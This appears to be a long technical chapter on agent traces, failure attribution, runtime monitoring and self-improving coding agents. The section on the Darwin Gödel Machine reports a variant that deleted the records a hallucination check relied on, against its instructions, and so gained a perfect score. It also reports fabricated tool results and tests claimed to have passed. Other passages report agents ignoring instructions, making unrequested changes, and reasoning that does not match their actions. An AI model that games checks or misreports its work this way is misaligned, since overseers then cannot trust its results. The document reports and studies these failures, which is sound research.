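An agent's token count is much larger than the text it reads and writes, because the harness sends the conversation again at every turn. Suppose the first prompt has s tokens and each turn adds a tokens, made up of the model's output and the tool's result. The first turn sends s tokens, the second s + a, the third s + 2a, and turn k sends s + (k − 1)a. Over n turns, the total input is

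s·n + a·n(n − 1)/2.

If the starting prompt is 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per turn, the prompts over 40 turns total 200,000 + 1,560,000, or 1.76 million tokens, though the last contains only 83,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the run to 80 turns raises the total to 6.72 million, nearly four times as much. Even in the short calendar run, the eight prompts add up to 61,700 tokens, while the conversation ends at 8,900.

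A provider can avoid most of the repeated work by caching, or storing the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when the next prompt begins the same way. In the 40-turn example, if the previous prompt is in the cache at every turn after the first, the model processes 83,000 new tokens and the other 1,677,000, about 95%, come from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as about 251,000 ordinary tokens, or 14% of the price without caching. This ignores any extra charge for writing to the cache.

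Caching doesn't make the context smaller, so the last prompt still takes up 83,000 tokens of the model's window. The saving depends on the beginning of the prompt staying the same, so a harness that put the current time on the first line would lose the cache at every turn.

Compaction shortens the prompts but interrupts the cache, because the model has to process the summary as new text. If the harness compacted the 40-turn run halfway through, bringing the prompt down to 7,000 tokens, total input would fall from 1.76 million tokens to about 1 million, plus the tokens needed to write the summary. Claude Code's compaction event records the approximate number of tokens before and after, but not the information that was lost.

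Token counts from different sources are not always comparable. OpenTelemetry recommends including cached tokens in the input count, while Claude Code's token metric counts ordinary input, cache reads and cache writes as separate types. At step 8 of the calendar run, OpenTelemetry's method gives 8,900 input tokens, of which 8,600 are cached. Claude Code's gives 8,600 cache reads and 300 tokens divided between ordinary input and cache writes. Comparing only the "input" figures would make it seem that Claude Code had used 300 tokens or fewer, while adding the cached tokens to OpenTelemetry's total would count them twice.

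When a subagent finishes, Claude Code emits an event whose `total_tokens` field covers only the subagent's last request, according to Anthropic. In the 40-turn example, that would be little more than 83,000 tokens instead of 1.76 million. Filtering the token metric to subagents gives the sum across requests. Cost figures are estimates, and until version 2.1.214 Claude Code could overstate both tokens and cost when a response's usage was reported in several parts.

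### What a stored trace leaves out

Companies are often most reluctant to store the content that would explain a failure, because a file the agent reads may contain customer records and a command may include a password. OpenTelemetry recommends that tools leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are large and sensitive, and describes two alternatives. A team can put the content on the spans themselves, which suits testing before release, or store it elsewhere with separate access rules and keep only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second option for live systems where volume or privacy is a concern. This lets an engineer see that a run was slow without being able to read what the user wrote.

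Claude Code's settings include or exclude whole categories of content, without searching it for secrets. Once a team turns on tool details, the collector receives the full text of each shell command, including any access key in it. Anthropic leaves the filtering to the team's own system. Filters work best on secrets with a recognisable form, such as keys that always begin with the same letters, and less well on passwords that people choose.

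Even with the prompt removed, the record is not anonymous, because each event includes the user's email address when they sign in with a Claude account. Claude Code has no separate identity for the agent, so a command the agent chose appears under the developer's name. The permission event helps somewhat, because it distinguishes approval by a person from approval by a rule. But it uses a single value for rules, `config`, which covers many cases, from company policy to a choice the user made earlier in the session.

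Teams running large systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail and a team keeps a random tenth, it can expect to keep two of the failures. Teams often decide whether to keep a run when it starts, when the model and type of operation are known but the outcome is not. A team that waits until the end can keep every run whose trace contains an error, but this would not help with the calendar run, which has none. To keep that run, the team would need to learn of the failure from outside the trace, such as from the user's complaint, before the system discarded the data.

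An agent with the right permissions could also change a record stored on its own machine. Sending events to a separate collector reduces that risk.

Even a complete, unaltered trace records what the agent did better than why. Claude Code never exports the model's extended thinking, even when it exports the rest of each request. When reasoning appears in a log, it is text the model wrote, and there is dispute over how well such text explains an action. With every setting turned on, the calendar trace would show the search, the file containing `to_local` and the edit that followed. A reader could see that the agent never checked whether the export code calls `to_local`, but would have to guess whether it had considered checking.

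## Finding the faulty step in a trace, 2025–2026

A failed test shows that a run went wrong, but not where. A long trace often contains several mistakes, but the agent corrects some of them and others don't affect the result. The mistake that causes the failure can look reasonable when the agent makes it, as it did at step 3 of the calendar run, when the agent settled on the wrong explanation.

Which step counts as faulty also depends on the definition. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use an imagined repair. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest counts. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at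 step t corrected. The faulty step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

This puts the calendar failure at step 3. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they assign the failure to that component. On a strict reading of their definition, the calendar failure occurs at step 8, because the agent could have opened the export code at any time before it stopped. A developer who blames step 3 would improve the search for the bug, while one who blames step 8 would add a check before the agent can finish.

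The choice of definition can also change a method's score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a judge (a language model that evaluates traces) on runs that often failed because the agent left something out. The judge did better when the researchers told it that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up. On a set of retail tasks, always choosing the last step, without reading the trace, was right 96% of the time, so a high score means little unless it beats this kind of simple rule.

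### How people labelled the traces

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from the failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The tasks are general questions that require searching the web or reading files, and few resemble a bug fix. TraceElephant, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, includes 44 failed runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified.

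*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenTelemetry traces, 31 of them from a coding agent. Its annotators marked every error they found, an average of 5.7 per trace, instead of choosing the one that decided the outcome. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 kinds, such as repeating a step or failing to recognise that the task is complete. Its taxonomy, MAST, describes a whole run and does not identify the step where the failure occurred.

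| Benchmark | Runs | Who labelled them | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184, all failed | Three experts in AI agents | Discussion of uncertain cases, then a review of each other's labels |
| TRAIL | 148, with 841 errors | Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging | Reviewers changed 5.3–5.6% of the spans in 63 traces |
| MAST | 1,642 | Mostly OpenAI's o1, after experts had developed the categories | κ = 0.88 among people on 15 traces; κ = 0.77 between o1 and people |
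| TraceElephant | 220, all failed | Experts, in several rounds | α = 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, before discussion |

The three Who&When annotators spent 84 hours labelling, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, so the final labels don't show how often people working alone would choose the same step. TRAIL's low rate of changes is also weak evidence of agreement, because the reviewers were correcting existing labels and about 71% of all spans in the benchmark contain no error.

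The α and κ values are more informative than raw agreement because they correct for chance. If two annotators agree on a share p of the labels and would agree on a share c by chance, then κ = (p − c)/(1 − c). In MAST, o1's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.77, which implies chance agreement of about 74%. Chance agreement is this high because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs. Despite the 94% agreement, o1 missed 23% of the failures that people had marked.

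*MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 of the MAST traces and added others to study what it calls implicit failures, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Two people then checked 45 traces and found 21 failures that the judge had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both people independently, so people also overlook failures.

### The scores

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4o for the faulty step. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. It was most accurate at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log (53.5% on average) and at finding the exact step when it read step by step (14.2%).

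That 14.2% is an average over very different runs. The automatically generated systems never took more than 10 steps, so a random guess was right 19.1% of the time. On these runs, the step-by-step method scored 25.5% when given the correct answer to the original question and 15.3% without it. On Magentic-One's longer runs, it scored 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it. All three methods scored almost zero on the longest runs, which had 93–130 steps. A prediction close to the error can still help a developer. When GPT-4o read the whole log, its prediction was within five steps of the error in 43.1% of Magentic-One's runs. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested several methods with a small Qwen model and found many predictions more than 30 steps away.

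Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on TRAIL in 2025, found 54.6% of the spans with errors in the question-answering traces and 23.8% in the coding traces. When it also had to name the right kind of error, it succeeded for 18.3% and 5.0%. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them. The location scores may overstate the models' ability because they don't penalise false alarms, so a judge that flagged every span would get 100%. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a later method tested on TRAIL, reports only spans cited in its verified evidence.

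Scores on Who&When have risen a great deal. *DeFA* (2026) found the exact faulty step in 52.7% of cases using GLM-5.2, the highest score reported here for that benchmark. On the text portion of its successor, Who&When Pro, ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 66.0–71.7%, depending on the model, and DeFA scored higher with every model. DeFA named the kind of error correctly less often, in 34–41% of cases.

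The gains are much less visible on coding traces. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, located the critical step in 54.0–73.8% of Who&When's automatically generated runs but in only 12.8–25.6% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult coding tasks. An answer counted as correct if it named the critical step or one up to three steps earlier.

*CodeTracer* (2026) adds 4,354 more coding-agent runs, labelled step by step. Its benchmark includes only the long runs with a clear chain of failures and enough evidence in the trace. The calendar run, which has no visible symptom, would probably not qualify.

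Part of the difficulty comes from missing information. When Chen and colleagues gave a judge only what each agent had written, as Who&When does, it found the right step in 17% of the TraceElephant runs. When they added each agent's inputs and a description of the system, the judge found it in 30%. Early errors were also harder to find in Magentic-One's runs, with accuracy of 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. A bad plan made early may have no visible effect until much later.

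### From the symptom to the cause

**Grouping failures.** A program can find errors that recur across unrelated tasks by removing details that vary, such as file names and line numbers, from error messages and then counting the matching messages. This method misses failures that raise no explicit error, which made up 75% of failures in the multi-agent systems that *MAESTRO* (2026) examined.

*The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, an undated company account of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, describes a system in which a language model reads thousands of user sessions a day and looks for recurring causes of inefficiency. It found that the agent often wrote commands such as `cd src && npm test`, which change folder before running a program. Kiro's shell tool rejects `cd` and takes the folder as a separate setting, so every attempt failed, and the agent needed an average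 of 2.7 extra turns to recover. These commands made up 3.46% of shell calls and affected 18% of sessions. Kiro's developers made the harness rewrite them automatically. They project that the failure rate will fall from 100% to about zero.

The other failure pattern produced no error message. The agent searched for files with `*.py`, which covers subfolders in many tools but not in Kiro's. The search returned nothing, so the agent concluded that the files did not exist. Adding one line to the tool's description reduced the share of searches with the wrong search pattern from 26.1% to 0.3%. The company itself measured these figures in live use, and they don't show whether the agent completed more tasks.

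Diagnoses can also be useful in aggregate, even when individual ones are unreliable. On Magentic-One's runs, all three methods tested by Zhang and colleagues correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. The Agent Debugger in *Agentic Harness Engineering* likewise reads many traces before another agent changes the harness. However, a large sample doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

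**Comparing passing and failing runs.** A method called FAMAS, which Chen and colleagues describe, reruns a failed task many times and applies spectrum analysis, a technique from ordinary software debugging. It gives a high score to actions that are common in failing runs and rare in passing ones. One widely used formula, Ochiai, is

score = f / √(F × (f + s)),

where F is the number of failing runs, f is how many of them contain the action, and s is how many passing runs contain it.

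Suppose the calendar task fails in six of ten reruns. All six failing runs and one of the four passing runs edit `to_local`, so the edit scores 6/√(6 × 7), or 0.93. All ten runs execute `tests/test_timezones.py`, which scores 6/√(6 × 10), or 0.77. The comparison correctly ranks the edit as more suspicious than the test. It doesn't flag the wrong conclusion at step 3, because a conclusion isn't an action that a program can count. A comparison also can't establish cause by itself, since two runs may differ in dozens of ways.

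*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents SOAP, a method that gives each step an error score by comparing it with a collection of other failed runs. SOAP needs no passing runs and no step labels for the collection. Labeling steps is the most expensive part of building a benchmark.

**Tracing back from the failure.** A failed test shows which result is wrong, and a developer can follow the trace backwards to find where that result came from. In the first section's example, the agent built a website in the wrong folder. The missing files lead back to that folder, and then to the failed `cd` at step 2. DeFA automates this kind of search by linking each step to its sources and later effects. With each of the three models tested, it found the exact faulty step 7.6–9.8 percentage points more often than the best competing method.

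The calendar run is harder to diagnose because the wrong times come from `csv_writer.py`, which no step in the trace touched. A developer has to look outside the trace for the reason.

**Rerunning from a changed step.** The most direct way to test whether a step caused the failure is to restore the run to just before that step, correct it and let the agent continue. This tests the repair that Zhang and colleagues only imagine. Rerunning requires a copy of the files and other conditions from that point, which a trace alone does not provide.

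Chen and colleagues tested a simple version on TraceElephant, in which an agent proposed possible causes from the trace, then replayed the suspected steps to check them. When the judge knew the correct outcome, this raised average accuracy on the exact step from 30.3% to 33.3%, a net gain of about six runs out of 220, and the number correct among the 44 coding runs rose from 13 to 15. When the judge didn't know the correct outcome, average accuracy with replay reached only 27.6%.

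One successful rerun is weak evidence that the corrected step was the faulty one. If an agent solves the task in 40% of reruns from step 3 with nothing changed, it also has a 40% chance of succeeding after an irrelevant change. Nine successes in ten reruns with the correction, compared with four in ten without it, would be much stronger evidence. Testing every suspected step this way takes many reruns, so it makes sense to shorten the list with the other techniques first.

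All of these techniques can produce wrong results when they start from a false premise. A model asked to explain a failure may give a diagnosis even when no failure occurred.

### Correcting the agent while it works

Kiro's harness can rewrite a `cd` command without any information about the task, because the error always looks the same. Correcting other errors requires judging what the agent is trying to do. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a second model reads the trace during the run and sends the coding agent advice.

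Researchers began with hundreds of runs that developers at Meta had marked "Dislike" and identified three main categories of misbehaviour. In specification drift, the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mostly loops, such as repeatedly reading the same unchanged file. In tool call failures, the agent keeps using a tool incorrectly or ignores its errors. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 then looked for these problems in nearly 43,000 runs from five weeks of normal use.

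| Misbehaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool | 14.02% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

These are estimates, since Nanda and colleagues required only that at least 80% of the classifier's detections be correct. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs versus 18.7%) but got into loops more often (3.6% versus 2.2%).

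Wink checks the trace at fixed intervals, such as every five steps. If it detects misbehaviour, it adds a short instruction, hidden from the user, to the agent's prompt. In one run, the user had asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent started reading the changes itself. Wink added an instruction to call the tool with the requested setting, and the agent did. Because the agent keeps working during each check, it may already have recovered when the instruction arrives.

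Another model read the 15 steps after each intervention and counted the run as recovered if the misbehaviour did not return and the agent made clear progress. By this measure, 90.9% of 5,194 runs with one intervention recovered, as did 79.1% of 5,360 runs with several. People checked a few dozen of these judgements and confirmed about 86% of the recoveries. Among runs that did not recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice (37%).

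Nanda and colleagues compared runs in which Wink only monitored the agent with runs in which it also intervened. Wink detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks in the first group and 15.1% in the second. This difference of 3.5 points is much smaller than the 90.9% recovery rate, but it is better evidence of Wink's effect because the recovery rate doesn't account for runs that would have recovered without help.

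A 15-day trial with Wink active in half of live use also found modest improvements. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and developers had to step in 4.2% less often. The reported measures don't include whether the finished code was correct.

Wink detects kinds of misbehaviour but does not look for the decisive error. It would probably not have intervened with the calendar agent, because that agent attempted the right task, did not repeat itself and used its tools correctly.

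### Written reasoning as evidence

Coding agents often write a sentence or two before each action, but these sentences can mislead someone trying to learn why a run failed, because they sometimes don't match the action. In one TRAIL trace, the agent wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. MAST has a category for such mismatches. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST's categories, puts their share at 13.2%. Its shares for several other categories are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so the 13.2% is probably their original figure and not a second measurement.

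An agent's written reasoning may match its action and still leave out what caused it. Chen and colleagues consider an agent's full input more important than its written reasoning for diagnosing failures in multi-agent systems. An agent's output can look the same whether it ignored a fact or never received it. A judge model's explanation of a failure may also leave out information the model has detected. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models that name the wrong step cannot find the right one or already hold that information internally but fail to express it.

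Written reasoning is still useful for forming hypotheses that a developer can test with reruns. Suppose the calendar agent had written at step 3 that `to_local` must be falling back to UTC. A developer could remove that sentence and rerun the task several times from that point. If the agent edited `to_local` just as often, the sentence was not necessary for the mistake, and the cause is probably something else the model had read. If the agent edited it less often, the sentence had some influence, though other parts of the prompt may have contributed too.

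## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code, 2025

The self-correction methods of 2023, including Reflexion, helped only with the task at hand. In 2025, researchers built several systems that use traces to change how an agent approaches later tasks, without retraining the model. GEPA rewrites an agent's prompts, ACE adds entries to a written playbook, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine edit the agent's own program. A bad change can harm every later task, so these systems need a way to decide which changes to keep.

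### GEPA: testing new prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method for improving the prompts of any system built from language-model calls. It begins with a simple prompt and a set of tasks, some for learning and others for choosing between prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, runs the system with it on a few learning tasks and records the traces.
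2. A model reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and any text from the scoring program, such as a compiler error. It considers which instructions led to success or failure and writes a new version.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks and discards it if the score doesn't improve.
4. If the score does improve, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on all the selection tasks.

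When GEPA has used up its allowance of runs, it returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection tasks.

In step 1, GEPA chooses among the prompts that have the top score on at least one selection task, leaving out any prompt that another matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA excludes C because A solves everything C does and more, but keeps B, which may contain a lesson that A lacks. A leads on three tasks and B on one, so the next round starts from A with a probability of 75% and from B with a probability of 25%. Always starting from the best prompt so far can leave the search stuck refining a single idea. On four sets of tasks, that approach raised the average score from 48.8 to 54.9, while GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3.

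One of the test systems answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt for its second search was a single line telling the model to write a query based on the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's version was several paragraphs long and told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the question was about a whole region and the first result covered only one parish, the model should search for the region.

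GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9 on six sets of held-out tasks. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9 using 24,000 runs per set, while GEPA used an average of 3,936. Reinforcement learning still scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

None of the six sets tests a coding agent. In an early experiment with code, GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialised AMD chip. Their average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4.25% to 30.52%. GEPA learned from the same tasks used to score it, which is reasonable if the goal is only to make those programs faster, but doesn't show that the lessons apply to other programs.

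### ACE: adding to a playbook

A model that rewrites all its instructions at once can lose what it learned in earlier rounds. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, the set of tasks in everyday apps. A model rewrote all its accumulated notes after each task. In one step it cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without any notes.

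ACE keeps the agent's notes in a playbook of separate entries. Each entry holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. A Generator attempts the task and marks which entries were useful or harmful. A Reflector draws lessons from the trace, and a Curator turns them into a few new or revised entries. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, merges these into the playbook, and a later step removes near-duplicates. A poor reflection can therefore add a bad entry but can't erase the whole playbook. Unlike GEPA, ACE does not have to test each change before keeping it.

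The experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles, with up to five passes through the training tasks. ACE raised the average score on held-out AppWorld tasks from 42.4 to 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA. ACE needed 357 runs and about 2.6 hours to build its playbook, while GEPA needed 1,434 runs and 15 hours. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) later used ACE as a baseline and reports higher training accuracy with 4.8 times fewer runs.

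The AppWorld score still reached 57.2 when the Reflector had no access to the correct solutions, because the agent could see whether its code ran successfully. When the task was to label figures in financial reports, nothing in the run showed whether a label was right. Updating the playbook after each answer without the correct labels lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%, while updating it with them raised accuracy to 76.7%. The same dependence on outside feedback limited self-correction in 2023, but the wrong lessons now persist in the playbook.

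The GEPA and ACE papers disagree about how long instructions should be. Agrawal and colleagues consider GEPA's short prompts an advantage. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortening removes details agents need, such as how to use a particular tool, but they acknowledge that concise instructions often work better for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. GEPA made its largest gains on HotpotQA, so their different conclusions may reflect different kinds of task.

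### Agents that edit their own program

A coding agent's harness is software, so the agent can edit it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describe systems that do this repeatedly. In each round, a version of the agent uses the results of earlier tests to change its own code, and the system then tests the new version on a benchmark. The underlying language models stay the same.

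| | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for some reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for edits and SWE-bench tasks, o3-mini for Polyglot tasks, o1 for diagnosis |
| Tasks | 50 from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style problems and two sets on editing and searching code | Up to 200 from SWE-bench Verified; in a separate run, 50 from Polyglot, exercises in six programming languages |
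| Rounds | 15 | 80 |
| Cost | About $7,000 | About $22,000 for SWE-bench |
| SWE-bench Verified, original to best version | 17% to 53% | 20% to 50% |

These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. The scores in the two columns aren't directly comparable because the tasks and time limits differed.

**The Self-Improving Coding Agent.** The best version so far makes the next edit. "Best" combines success with cost and speed on each task:

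U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s)).

The system stops a run after five minutes and halves its value. By this formula, an agent that fails immediately at no cost gets 0.5, the same as one that succeeds after almost five minutes at a cost of $10. The formula therefore gives considerable weight to changes that only make the agent faster or cheaper.

The original agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Early versions added tools that edit part of a file, and the ninth added a tool that uses the structure of the code to find definitions. The SWE-bench score fell from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14 and was 51% in the last round.

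Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the initial gain to faster editing and lower cost. The five-minute limit had kept the original score below what the model could achieve, so part of the improvement came from finishing in time. The agent barely improved in another experiment, which used mathematics and science questions that o3-mini already answered well. They also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, and a poor first idea could lead to a series of variations on it.

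The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for a coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on a benchmark. It also keeps an archive of variants and can return to any that hasn't reached a perfect score.

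The archive starts with one simple agent. To choose a parent for the next variant, the system gives each agent a weight that depends on its score α, between 0 and 1, and on n, the number of working variants already made from it:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working variants gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no working variants gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker but less explored agent.

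A separate model, o1, then reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and implements it in a copy of its own code. The new variant attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a variant attempts another 140 tasks if it scores over 40% and ranks among the top two.

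A variant enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. About half of the SWE-bench variants did. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage. The best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. It solved about as many of the 200 tasks as OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51%.

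Jenny Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row tests whether an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving agents. With the original agent as a fixed editor, the system still produced a variant that scored 39%, so 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench did not require the editor to improve. The other 11 points are evidence that improving the editor helped, but the full system also cost more than twice as much to run as the fixed-editor version. The Polyglot result is unlikely to be luck, because three runs of the full system averaged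 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### A perfect score without a solution

These systems optimize whatever the score measures. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's objective so that it searched for prompts that hurt performance. It found one, containing irrelevant trivia, that reduced GPT-5 Mini's pass@1 on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote imaginary tool calls and their results as plain text when its prompt became very long, including tests that had supposedly passed. Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could solve this problem, with a maximum score of 2. One variant reached 2.0 after only two edits. It had removed records that the check needed to recognise invented tool calls, although its instructions told it not to change them, so the model could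 still invent results without the check detecting them.

The gaming could not be detected from the score, but the researchers also monitored code changes and found it in the edit that produced the variant. They had already hidden the checking code from the agent, having found that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Another variant partly solved the real problem but scored lower, at 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the variant that gamed the check.

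Later systems have also gamed their scores, and some developers now use stricter tests. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a system called AIDE² modifies itself but keeps each change only after a hidden evaluation.

### Better edits or more attempts?

Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If all 16 versions of the Self-Improving Coding Agent had been equally good, each with a 17% chance of solving any task, the highest score on 50 tasks would typically have been about 27%. Luck alone therefore can't explain 53%, but it could easily explain the three-task difference between 47% in round 9 and 53% in round 14.

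Some edits give the agent more attempts at a task, which makes it harder to separate the value of the edit from the value of the extra attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent tries up to three times if its changes are empty or affect only test files. Other edits made the agent produce several solutions and had a model choose between them. Jenny Zhang and colleagues report that higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the original, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. None of their baselines gives the original agent the same budget to make several attempts at each task. Olausson and colleagues did match budgets in this way when they compared repairs with fresh programs. The Self-Improving Coding Agent is less open to this objection because its average cost per task fell from $1.91 to $1.70.

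GEPA and ACE have stronger evidence of improvement on new tasks than the two self-editing agents, because their main results come from held-out tasks. The self-editing agents' headline scores come from tasks that also guided the search. Jenny Zhang and colleagues' best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was 24 points on the selection tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark.

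The o1 model received the benchmark's hidden tests when it diagnosed a failure, though the agent doing the tasks did not. The tests therefore weren't entirely separate from the search either. Jenny Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that the agents had memorised solutions.

Their best evidence of wider usefulness comes from testing an agent on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop it. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot made a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%.

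Changing the language model also gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. But the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini scored only about one point higher than the original with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Its edits may have mainly compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

Later researchers changed parts of the search that the Darwin Gödel Machine had left fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a variant by the whole line of agents descended from it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. Agents built on stronger models start with higher scores, which leaves less room for large gains. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists an improvement from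 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified for Live-SWE-agent, which creates new tools while it works.

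## Giving coding agents the telemetry of the programs they write, 2026

The self-editing agents of 2025 learned from records of their own work. In 2026, several companies also let coding agents read the telemetry of the programs they were writing. The agent runs the program and queries its logs, metrics and traces. It then changes the code, runs the program again and compares the measurements.

### OpenAI's product written by Codex

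*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the team's tools. As Codex produced more changes, people could no longer test them fast enough, so the team gave it ways to examine the running application.

Each change gets its own copy of the application. Codex can operate that copy through a browser, take screenshots and reproduce bugs. The copy sends its logs, metrics and traces to a store that lasts only until the task ends, and Codex searches the logs with the query language LogQL and the metrics with PromQL. No other copy writes to that store, so an error there can't come from another agent's work.

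This lets an engineer set targets that the agent can measure. Lopopolo's examples are that the service must start in under 800 milliseconds and that no span in four important user journeys may last longer than two seconds. Suppose startup takes 1,300 ms, including 700 ms to load data for a rarely used page. Codex could find that span, postpone the loading until someone opens the page, restart the application and measure a startup time of about 600 ms. The first visitor to the page would then wait an extra 700 ms, which the startup target doesn't cover.

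Telemetry was one part of a larger harness. The team first tried a single large AGENTS.md file, but it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with about 100 lines that point to documents elsewhere in the repository. Custom code checkers enforce the architecture, and their error messages include instructions for the fix. People spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until the team gave that job to recurring Codex tasks.

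OpenAI reports that the repository reached about a million lines in five months, through roughly 1,500 merged changes. It estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but nobody built the product by hand for comparison. Lopopolo cautions that the results depend heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that the team doesn't know how well the design will hold up over years.

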